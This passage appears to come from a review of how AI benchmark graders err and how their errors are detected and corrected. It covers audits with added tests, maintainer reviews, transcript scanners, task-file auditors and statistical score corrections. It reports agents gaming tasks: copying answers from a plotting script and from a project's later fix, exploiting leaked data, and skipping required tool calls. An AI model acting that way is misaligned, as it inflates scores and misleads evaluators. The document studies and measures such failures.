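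However, the rule can miss a clear requirement. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip one because nothing rewards them for meeting it, or may all misread the task in the same way. The rule can also count a requirement as implied because enough models happen to meet it, even if a careful person would not have inferred it.

Explicit requirements can also be debatable. In another DeepSWE task, the instruction said that a program should send secure cookies only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic. One attempt also sent them over WSS, which is encrypted too but is used for a different kind of connection. TestJack rejected the attempt, which follows the wording of the instruction, but an expert could reasonably argue that the attempt respected the rule's purpose.

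A cheaper version of TestJack shows how much the results depend on these decisions. It audits a few attempts at each task and applies the resulting tests to all the others, which cut the cost by 85% on three of the benchmarks. It rejected 72% of the attempts that the full audit rejected, but only 49% of its rejections matched the full audit's. On DeepSWE it would lower the score to 16.5%, compared with 25.8% after the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear instructions. Deciding which version is more accurate would require human labels.

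TestJack has the opposite bias from a review of failures. It examined 4,487 passes and none of the 4,375 fails, so it could only lower scores. Valid work could fail at least a fifth of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the corrected score of 36.4% may well be too low.

### METR's comparison with maintainers' decisions

Extra tests check only what code does. The maintainers of a software project, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared code, also care about how it is written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares their decisions with the verdicts of SWE-bench Verified's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

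METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any refusal.

The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise a human patch that the project had already merged, or guess from a patch's style that a model had written it. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

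The human patches provide a baseline. The projects had merged all of them, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68%, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would accept them on 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 35%. The gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate then shrinks from 36 percentage points to 25.

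Averaged over the five models, the actual gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. In the example above, that would put the adjusted rate between 30% and 45%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but even 45% is well below the 60% that passed the tests.

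METR's main analysis assumes that the maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. That is reassuring, but the sample wasn't random, and it is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit also found dozens of tasks in this benchmark whose tests could reject valid fixes.

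### Is a refusal to merge a grading error?

Whether a passing patch that a maintainer refused is a false pass depends on the reason for the refusal. METR's categories include failing to properly resolve the reported problem, breaking other code, and poor code quality. In the first two cases, if the maintainer is right, the patch doesn't do what the task asked and the grader should not have passed it. Maintainers can also be wrong, since they judged the patches by reading them.

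Poor code quality alone doesn't make a pass on a SWE-bench task wrong. The task is to fix a reported problem, and a long-winded fix that works does that, though the project's maintainers might still reject the code. If the instructions had also required the agent to follow the project's coding standards, a rejection for breaking them would reveal a grading error, because the tests don't check for them.

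The human baseline is another reason not to count every rejection as an error. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, though on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable change. Many of these rejections were probably over finishing touches that reviewers disagree about.

TestJack's results on the same benchmark also suggest that false passes explain only part of the gap. It rejected 7.6% of passes for behaviour that violated the instruction, while METR's maintainers would not merge half. The comparison is loose because TestJack audited a newer model on all 500 tasks and may have missed faults that a maintainer would notice. Still, a large share of the maintainers' refusals probably reflects a higher standard than the benchmark's.

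METR doesn't present its result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch without feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. METR warns against reading a score of 60% as the share of real problems that an agent can resolve. An evaluator who wants to make that claim needs to report the maintainers' acceptance rate beside the test score and count the reasons for refusal separately.

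## Can models do the reviewing?

People can read only a small part of what agents produce. Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A million-token transcript would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. Evaluators can read a sample, or have a model read everything and show them the parts that look wrong.

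### How a transcript scanner works

A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts. The simplest kind searches for words. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe using one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, when a model scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. But models refuse in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords.

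A scanner built on a language model can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it. It usually works in four steps:

1. A person writes a rubric for one kind of flaw, with levels of severity.
2. A model reads the transcript with the rubric and, if available, the reference solution, which the agent never saw.
3. The model returns a score and an explanation that cites particular messages.
4. A person reads the cited messages and decides whether the flaw is real.

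In one CORE-Bench task, for example, the agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. Instead, it copied the labels from the plotting script's code without running anything. A scanner gave this transcript the highest severity score and cited the messages in which the agent opened the script. The human reviewer gave it the same score.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people read some transcripts before they write a rubric. Runs that passed in suspiciously few steps are a good place to start because the agent may have found a shortcut.

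### Four scanners and their development

Mohl and colleagues measured how well scanners detect four flaws, which they chose from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a published list of validity criteria:

- **Leaked answer:** the agent can find the answer without doing the task, for instance in a results file.
- **Tool failure:** a tool or service that the task requires is missing or broken.
- **Guessable answer:** there are so few plausible answers that guessing often works.
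- **Unclear format:** the instruction doesn't specify something the grader requires, such as units or precision.

People and scanners scored each transcript from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evidence of the flaw and a 1 meant possible evidence. A 2 meant a clear flaw that didn't appear to affect the result, and a 3 meant a clear flaw that affected whether attempts passed. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as flags.

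Few of the first transcripts contained clear flaws, so the team planted some. They disabled tools, deleted format requirements from instructions, and gave agents the reference solution with an order, hidden from the scanners, not to reveal it. Agents with the solution often still attempted the task in good faith, and sometimes failed, leaving little or no sign of the leak in their transcripts. When the team told agents to announce that they knew the answer, the scanners almost always flagged the transcripts, but such announcements are unrealistic. A scanner can only detect what appears in a transcript, so it can miss a serious leak that no agent has yet exploited.

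The team used the planted flaws only to develop the scanners. They then froze the scanners and tested them on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and on three benchmarks they had not used in development: KernelBench, τ²-bench and CVE-Bench.

### How the scanners compared with people

Human reviewers graded separate samples of test transcripts for the four flaws, 742 in total. In the results below, sensitivity is the share of flawed transcripts that the scanner flagged. Weighted kappa measures agreement on the scores from 0 to 3.

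| Flaw (transcripts reviewed) | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable answer (79) | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Leaked answer (333) | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Unclear format (163) | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
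| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Tool failure (167) | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.4 was good at detecting guessable answers, while Sonnet 4.6 was close to useless at detecting tool failures. GPT-5.4's F1 for tool failures is also low, although its sensitivity and specificity look respectable. Real tool failures were rare, so most of its flags were false alarms, about five for every real failure. Its sensitivity is also uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 42% to 100%) because reviewers found only ten transcripts with a tool failure.

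Many of the false alarms came from misunderstanding the benchmark. GPT-5.4 flagged missing software in CORE-Bench as a tool failure, although installing it is part of the task. In τ²-bench, where a customer talks to a service agent, GPT-5.4 flagged ordinary conversation as leaked answers, for example when the agent told the customer which order contained a tablet. Both models flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript for leaked answers, probably because the tasks require the agent to break into a website and find hidden information.

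The scanners still found important flaws. In a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, an agent searched the project's history, found the developers' later fix and copied it, including the comments. Mohl and colleagues say their reviewers would have struggled to find some of the flaws without help.

### Why the sampling needed reweighting

Because a random sample would have contained few flawed transcripts, the team aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. It then weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

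The weighting greatly changes the result for unclear formats. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts in the reviewed sample, or 70%, but its weighted sensitivity is only 25%. Reviewers had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones, so each of the six misses counts for much more in the weighted figure. Its weighted kappa is still 0.74, partly because that measure treats scoring a 2 as a 1 as a small error, even though the transcript then goes unflagged.

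Unlike the reviewers of the development set, the test reviewers could see the scanners' output as they graded, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Weighted kappa was higher on the test set in seven of the eight rows, and for GPT-5.4 on unclear formats it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. That is surprising because the team had tuned the scanners on the development set. The two sets contain different benchmarks and the test sample had more flagged transcripts, so seeing the output may explain only part of the rise. Still, the figures in the table probably make the scanners look somewhat better than they are.

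### How many clean transcripts support a low flaw rate?

If a reader finds no flaws in 60 transcripts, the rule of three supports a flaw rate below 5%, but only if the reader misses nothing. A reader who notices a share s of the flaws needs about 60/s transcripts for the same bound.

Mohl and colleagues assume that people notice 80% of flaws and scanners notice 50%. On those assumptions, finding no flaws in about 75 transcripts read by people, or 120 read by a scanner, supports a flaw rate below 5%. The calculation also assumes no false alarms, so a person has to check every flag.

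The assumption about scanners is too optimistic for many of those tested, because five of the eight sensitivities in the table are below 50%. A scanner that detects only 17% of flaws would need about 350 transcripts. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks.

### BenchGuard and the comparison of task files

A model can also look for faults in a task before any agent has attempted it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment. BenchGuard reports contradictions between them for experts to assess.

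On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script searched for the drug's name, "Foscarnet". Each looks reasonable alone, which may be why several rounds of human review missed the mismatch. Because BenchGuard itself found all 12 defects, they don't show how many it missed.

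BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified the exact cause of 83.3% of these issues, for less than $15. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 54.2%.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale with Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects each benchmark's files, and a second reads them and reports issues with evidence and a suggested repair. To rate severity, the auditor judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instruction, would produce something the tests accept. An issue is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require with some effort, and major if expertise wouldn't be enough.

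The auditor, running on Claude Opus 4.7, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, asks what kind of building a painting was made for. The stored answer is "royal palace", but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, made for a convent in Florence. A reviewer confirmed the error.

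The team ran the auditor on Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its findings with three lists of known issues. In the table, recall is the share of listed issues that the auditor found, and precision is the share of its findings that match the list. The first figure in each pair counts only findings with the same root cause as a listed issue, and the second also counts partial matches.

| List of known issues | Issues | Recall | Precision |
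|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs by Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers | 21 | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |
| Experts' revisions of BIXBench | 24 | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| BenchGuard's findings on ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |

The Terminal-Bench comparison is the most persuasive because the maintainers made their repairs without seeing the audit. The precision figures are minimums, since a finding that isn't on a list may still be correct. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had not repaired, fully confirming eight and partly confirming one.

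They also manually reviewed 56 major findings from audits of task files. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read agents' transcripts, the figures were 92% and 96%. The reviewers belonged to the team that built the tool, so an outside review would be more convincing.

### How much of the 25.7% would survive a human check?

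If the 73% and 91% applied to every flagged task, about 19% to 23% of all tasks would have a major issue. This correction is rough because flagged tasks average 1.6 major findings each, and a task needs only one valid finding to count as defective. Multiplying by 73% may therefore remove too many tasks.

A bigger problem is that the 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in the medical or safety categories. Those two categories account for 23% of the audited tasks but 38% of the tasks with major issues. The auditor flagged 195 of the 200 tasks it read in one medical benchmark, ClinBench, and 115 of 116 in a safety benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Such a high rate could result from either a defect common to all the tasks or a single misunderstanding of the benchmark's design, as with the scanners on CVE-Bench. Checking a few of these tasks by hand would help determine which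 explanation is correct.

On coding tasks, the auditor probably reported too few issues. It found major ones in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's engineers had examined only 138 of those tasks and found material defects in 82. In SWE-Bench Pro, it found major issues in 12% of tasks, while human reviewers judged at least a fifth to be unfair. Different standards explain some of this gap, since an issue that the auditor rates as minor can still cause competent developers to fail. Faults that appear only at run time may also contribute. The 25.7% should therefore be read as the share of tasks that one model flagged with one rubric. It supports the claim that serious defects are common, but it can't be used to compare medical and coding benchmarks.

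Across eight benchmarks, the auditor reported more major issues when it could read transcripts, and the audit of task files alone had caught only about half of those issues. Some faults are easier to see in an agent's attempt, while others, such as vague metadata, show up mainly in the files.

### Scores after removing the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated published scores without the tasks that the transcript-reading auditor had flagged. Removing every flagged task raised the average score by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% if only tasks with major issues were removed. Some systems moved eight places in the rankings when all the flagged tasks were removed.

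These gains may overstate how many attempts the graders had wrongly failed. Removing difficult tasks raises scores even if every task is fair, and an auditor that sees which attempts failed may be more likely to flag those tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it wasn't simply reporting failures. A stronger test would be to remove equally difficult tasks that the auditor had not flagged and compare the rise in scores.

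### Using transcripts to explain a score

Scanners can also show that a correct verdict is misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents based on nine models, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

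A grader is right to fail an agent that refuses a challenge, because the agent hasn't solved it. But the failure doesn't show whether the agent could have solved it. If a model refuses in 10% of its attempts and passes 45% overall, it passes half of the attempts in which it doesn't refuse. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the model could be needs to report refusals separately.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent, a transcript-analysis tool, with GPT-5 as the judge. According to Mohl and colleagues, the leaderboard includes 21,730 attempts, and Docent exposed a leak of benchmark data in a τ-bench agent that used worked examples. The leaderboard's team also compared success rates with and without certain behaviours, such as an agent checking its own work, in 1,634 transcripts from other benchmarks. These comparisons depend on the judge's accuracy. If GPT-5 detects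 such checks more readily in successful attempts, the checks will seem more useful than they are.

### The regress objection

A model that reviews a grader is itself a kind of grader, so someone has to validate it too. If another model checks the reviewer, someone then has to validate that model.

The usual reply is that the reviewing model only has to direct people's attention, and a person then decides. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, a researcher read the agents' summaries before judging each task. Tu and colleagues likewise intend BenchGuard's findings for expert review. This reply works well when the question is whether a particular defect exists. Anyone can open the ScienceAgentBench files and see that the instruction specifies SMILES while the script checks for a name. If most flags are false alarms, the reviewers lose time, but the defects they confirm are still real.

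The reply covers only flags that people have checked. Checking flags can reveal a scanner's precision but not its sensitivity, and GPT-5.4's result on unclear formats shows how many flaws can remain among unflagged transcripts. A claim that a benchmark is clean, or that only 5% of its tasks are faulty, therefore requires people to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. People have also reviewed only a small fraction of the flags behind the 25.7%, so the reply doesn't cover that total either.

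A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the development set, people found 32 transcripts with a leaked answer. GPT-5.4 missed 15 of them and Sonnet 4.6 missed 17. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about eight of the same transcripts, but they missed 12 of the same ones. The numbers are small, and some transcripts may be hard to judge, but the excess suggests that models from different developers share some blind spots.

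A grader and a reviewer can also miss the same problems. If a model judge passes an attempt because its closing message sounds convincing, a scanner may accept the same message and raise no flag. An auditor may miss an ambiguity in an instruction because it makes the same assumption as the agents. Nearly all the top systems pass some SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, and a model with the same tendencies might not detect the omission. People who check the unflagged sample should therefore record their own verdicts before seeing any model's.

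## How do grader errors distort scores, and can the scores be corrected?

Once an evaluator has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity on labelled attempts, they can use a formula to calculate how far the grader's errors move a score. Solving the formula for the true score gives an estimate of it.

### The pass rate that a grader reports

Let θ be the true share of valid attempts. The grader passes a share q₁ of the valid attempts and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the invalid ones. The pass rate it reports is therefore

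p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The table applies this to a grader with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.80.

| True rate | Valid attempts passed | Invalid attempts passed | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 34% | +14 points |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 55% | +5 points |
| 70% | 63% | 6% | 69% | −1 point |
| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% | −7 points |

The error changes sign because a weak system produces many invalid attempts that the grader can wrongly pass, while a strong system produces many valid attempts that the grader can wrongly reject. The two kinds of mistake cancel at θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is two-thirds here. If an evaluator checked this grader only on a system near that point, the score would look almost perfect, but it could be off by 14 points on a weaker system.

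Grader errors also shrink the differences between systems. The 20% and 50% systems are truly 30 points apart, but their reported scores are 21 points apart. If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, here 0.70. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes valid and invalid answers equally often.

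### Running the formula backwards

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the reported 55%, the corrected score is (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the inputs. With J at 0.70, a one-point error in p moves the estimate by 1.4 points. If q₁ were 0.60 and q₀ were 0.50, J would be 0.10 and the same error would move the estimate by ten points. When q₀ + q₁ equals 1, every system gets the same pass rate from the grader, so no formula can recover θ.

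The correction can also give impossible scores. If this grader passed 15% of a system's answers, the formula would return −7%, because a grader that passes 20% of invalid answers should pass about 20% even when every answer is invalid. A small shortfall may be due to chance, in which case the evaluator can report zero, but a large one suggests that the error rates don't apply to this system.

### An interval from 200 labels

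In practice the evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does this with a calibration set, which is a set of attempts that have both a human label and a grader's verdict. The corrected score then has two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of graded attempts and the limited number of labels. Its variance is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

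where n is the number of graded attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid answers in the calibration set.

Suppose the 55% comes from 1,000 attempts, and that in a separate calibration set the grader passed 90 of 100 valid answers and failed 80 of 100 invalid ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1,000 graded attempts | 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000 | 0.00025 |
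| Specificity, from 100 invalid answers | 0.50² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 | 0.00040 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 valid answers | 0.50² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.00023 |

The sum is about 0.00087. Dividing by 0.70² gives 0.00178. The standard error is the square root of this, 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is 50% ± 8.3 points, or 41.7% to 58.3%. An adjustment for small samples reduces the lower end to 41.4%. The usual interval around the raw score, 51.9% to 58.1%, is much narrower but does not contain the true value.

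More than 70% of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so grading more attempts hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ± 7.0 points.

The evaluator can sometimes narrow it by choosing how many valid and invalid answers to label. The paper's rule is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

which puts more labels on the kind of answer that is more common and that the grader gets wrong more often. For the 55% system, the rule divides 200 labels into 107 invalid and 93 valid answers, which is practically an even split. For the system with a reported rate of 34%, it gives 147 and 53, and the interval narrows from ± 10.0 to ± 8.8 points. The paper suggests labelling about ten answers of each kind first, to get rough error rates for the rule. The difficulty is that nobody knows which answers are invalid until an expert has labelled them, so the rule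 is most useful to an evaluator who already has a labelled pool to draw from.

The 200 labels could instead be used to estimate the pass rate directly, without the grader. If experts label 200 random attempts by the system and pass half of them, the 95% interval is 50% ± 6.9 points, which is narrower than the corrected score's interval. The paper derives a condition for the correction to be more precise than this. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a true rate of 50% and unlimited graded attempts. None of seven model judges met the condition on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction's main advantage is therefore that one calibration set can be reused for every system, provided the error rates are the same for all of them. Estimating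 the rate directly takes 200 new labels for each system.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines human labels with automated verdicts without estimating q₁ and q₀. The evaluator has experts label a random sample of the system's own attempts, measures how far the grader's pass rate on that sample exceeds the experts', and subtracts the difference from the grader's score. Suppose the grader passes 110 of 200 labelled attempts and the experts pass 100. The grader's pass rate is five percentage points too high, so its score of 55% on the other 1,000 attempts is corrected to 50%. *ARES* (2023) was an early application of PPI to model judges, and it evaluated systems that look up documents before answering.

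A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = experts' rate on the labelled attempts + λ × (grader's rate on the unlabelled attempts − grader's rate on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Suppose that in another sample of 200 attempts the experts pass 53% and the grader passes 57%, while the grader passes only 55% of the remaining attempts. The two-point difference between the grader's pass rates suggests the labelled attempts happened to be better than average. PPI lowers the experts' 53% by the full two points, to 51%. With λ at 0.59, the best value for this grader and these sample sizes, PPI++ lowers it to 51.8%.

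*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for these methods. For the worked example, with 200 labels and 1,000 other attempts, the formulas give these intervals.

| Method | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 8.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points |
| PPI | ± 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.3 points |

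Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for the three methods that use the grader. If the labelled and unlabelled attempts are random draws from the same population, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has a smaller variance still.

The evaluator would need about 340 labels to reach ± 5.3 points without the grader, so the grader has added the equivalent of 140 labels. Even with unlimited graded attempts, the 200 labels would give no more precision than about 400 labels alone, because the grader's verdicts predict the experts' verdicts imperfectly.

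A test on real data shows a similar but smaller gain. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe in 568 conversations that experts had already labelled. Claude flagged 65.5% of them, while the experts flagged 52.5%. With Claude's judgments and only 100 of the expert labels, PPI++ estimated the unsafe rate as precisely as 143 expert labels would alone. Sampling and correcting each of five application areas separately raised that figure to 157. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 expert labels per group for the usual confidence intervals. Their test averaged only 20 per area, but the intervals still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

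Weak judges add little precision. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Chatbot Arena with 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models and judges with J from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By the usual formula, the labels alone would have given intervals at most about 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

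### Labels from a different mix of attempts

PPI loses its advantage when the labelled attempts come from another system. Suppose the evaluator reuses the five-point adjustment for a system whose true rate is 20%. The grader reports 34%, so the adjusted score is 29%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate, (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 20%, because q₁ and q₀ don't depend on how many answers are valid. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this in simulations that varied the share of valid answers in the calibration set.

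An evaluator who can label a random sample from every system should therefore use PPI++. An evaluator with only older labels from other systems needs the Rogan–Gladen correction, and has to assume that the grader's error rates are the same on the new system.

### When the grader treats systems differently

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose systems A and B both have a true rate of 60%, and the grader passes 90% of valid answers from each. It fails 95% of A's invalid answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B ends its failed attempts with a more convincing report. The reported scores are

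- A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56%
- B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 62%

B appears to lead by six points. If the evaluator corrects both scores using error rates measured on A, A's score becomes 60% and B's becomes 67%. With error rates measured on B, the scores become 51% and 60%. The false lead grows in both cases because the correction divides it by J. Both scores come to 60% only if the evaluator corrects each system's score using error rates measured on that system.

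Applying the same correction to every system can't change their ranking, because each score goes through the same increasing formula. If the grader's error rates are the same for every system, the raw ranking was already right, apart from chance. If the error rates differ, the correction leaves any ranking errors in place and may exaggerate the gaps between scores.

System-specific corrections can fix a wrong ranking, but they also add noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the data for calibration. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, the raw scores matched the human ranking in none of 100 random splits, and the corrected scores matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the correction reduced the number of correct rankings from 86 to 46. It helped GPT-4.1 only when the calibration share rose to 40%, where the corrected scores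 gave 75 correct rankings and the raw scores gave 61.

### Shared calibration on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key gave the true accuracy. Calibration used a random third of the questions. The shared version used labels for Qwen's answers only, treating Gemma as a new model with no labels yet.

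The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, system-specific | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
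| PPI++, system-specific | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain deficit. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's valid answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed most of the bias, but they used twice as many labels and produced an interval too wide to be useful.

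PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead. Using a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same overestimate (+13.7). PPI++ gives the labelled answers more weight when a judge is weak, which suggests that the calibration questions favoured Gemma 3 by chance. If so, a different random third of the questions might have given a better result.

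Fiedler proposes that, before trusting a corrected comparison, evaluators report J for each system and the difference in J between systems, all with intervals. These checks gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still reported a deficit between models that were practically tied. The checks can therefore rule out shared calibration but can't show that it is safe. They also require labels for every system, so sharing a calibration saves much less labelling.

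A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled and the reported lead of 2.5 points was close to the true lead of 2.6.

### Do judges favour their own model family?

Evaluators often suspect that a model judge is lenient towards models from its own family (those from the same developer or built on the same base). Such leniency would mean a higher q₁ or a lower q₀ for those models. A higher score for a related model isn't evidence of leniency, because that model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this as a central problem for the research and cites several studies that adjust for answer quality.

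After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. It did not find that Llama or Mistral models favoured other models from their own family.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, the judge showed a preference for the other model's answers in 9 of 12 pairings. If each result were a coin toss, nine or more of the 12 would show a preference about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at most. The evidence that some judges favour their own answers is stronger than the evidence that they favour answers from related models.

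Choosing a judge from an unrelated family doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large, which was unrelated to both models, scored Gemma 3 below Qwen by 12.7 points. Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as Gemma 3, scored it below Qwen by 11.5 points. Bias toward a judge's own family therefore didn't cause the unequal errors, and only labels for each system's answers revealed them.

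### Correcting the score or repairing the grader

Correction can fix an average score but not the verdicts on individual attempts. In the worked example, the grader passes 550 of 1,000 attempts, of which about 450 are valid, and fails 450, of which about 50 are valid. The correction estimates that 500 attempts are valid but doesn't identify them. That estimate is enough for a leaderboard score, but it doesn't help in training, where each verdict rewards or discourages a particular answer, or in checking whether a model completed a dangerous task even once.

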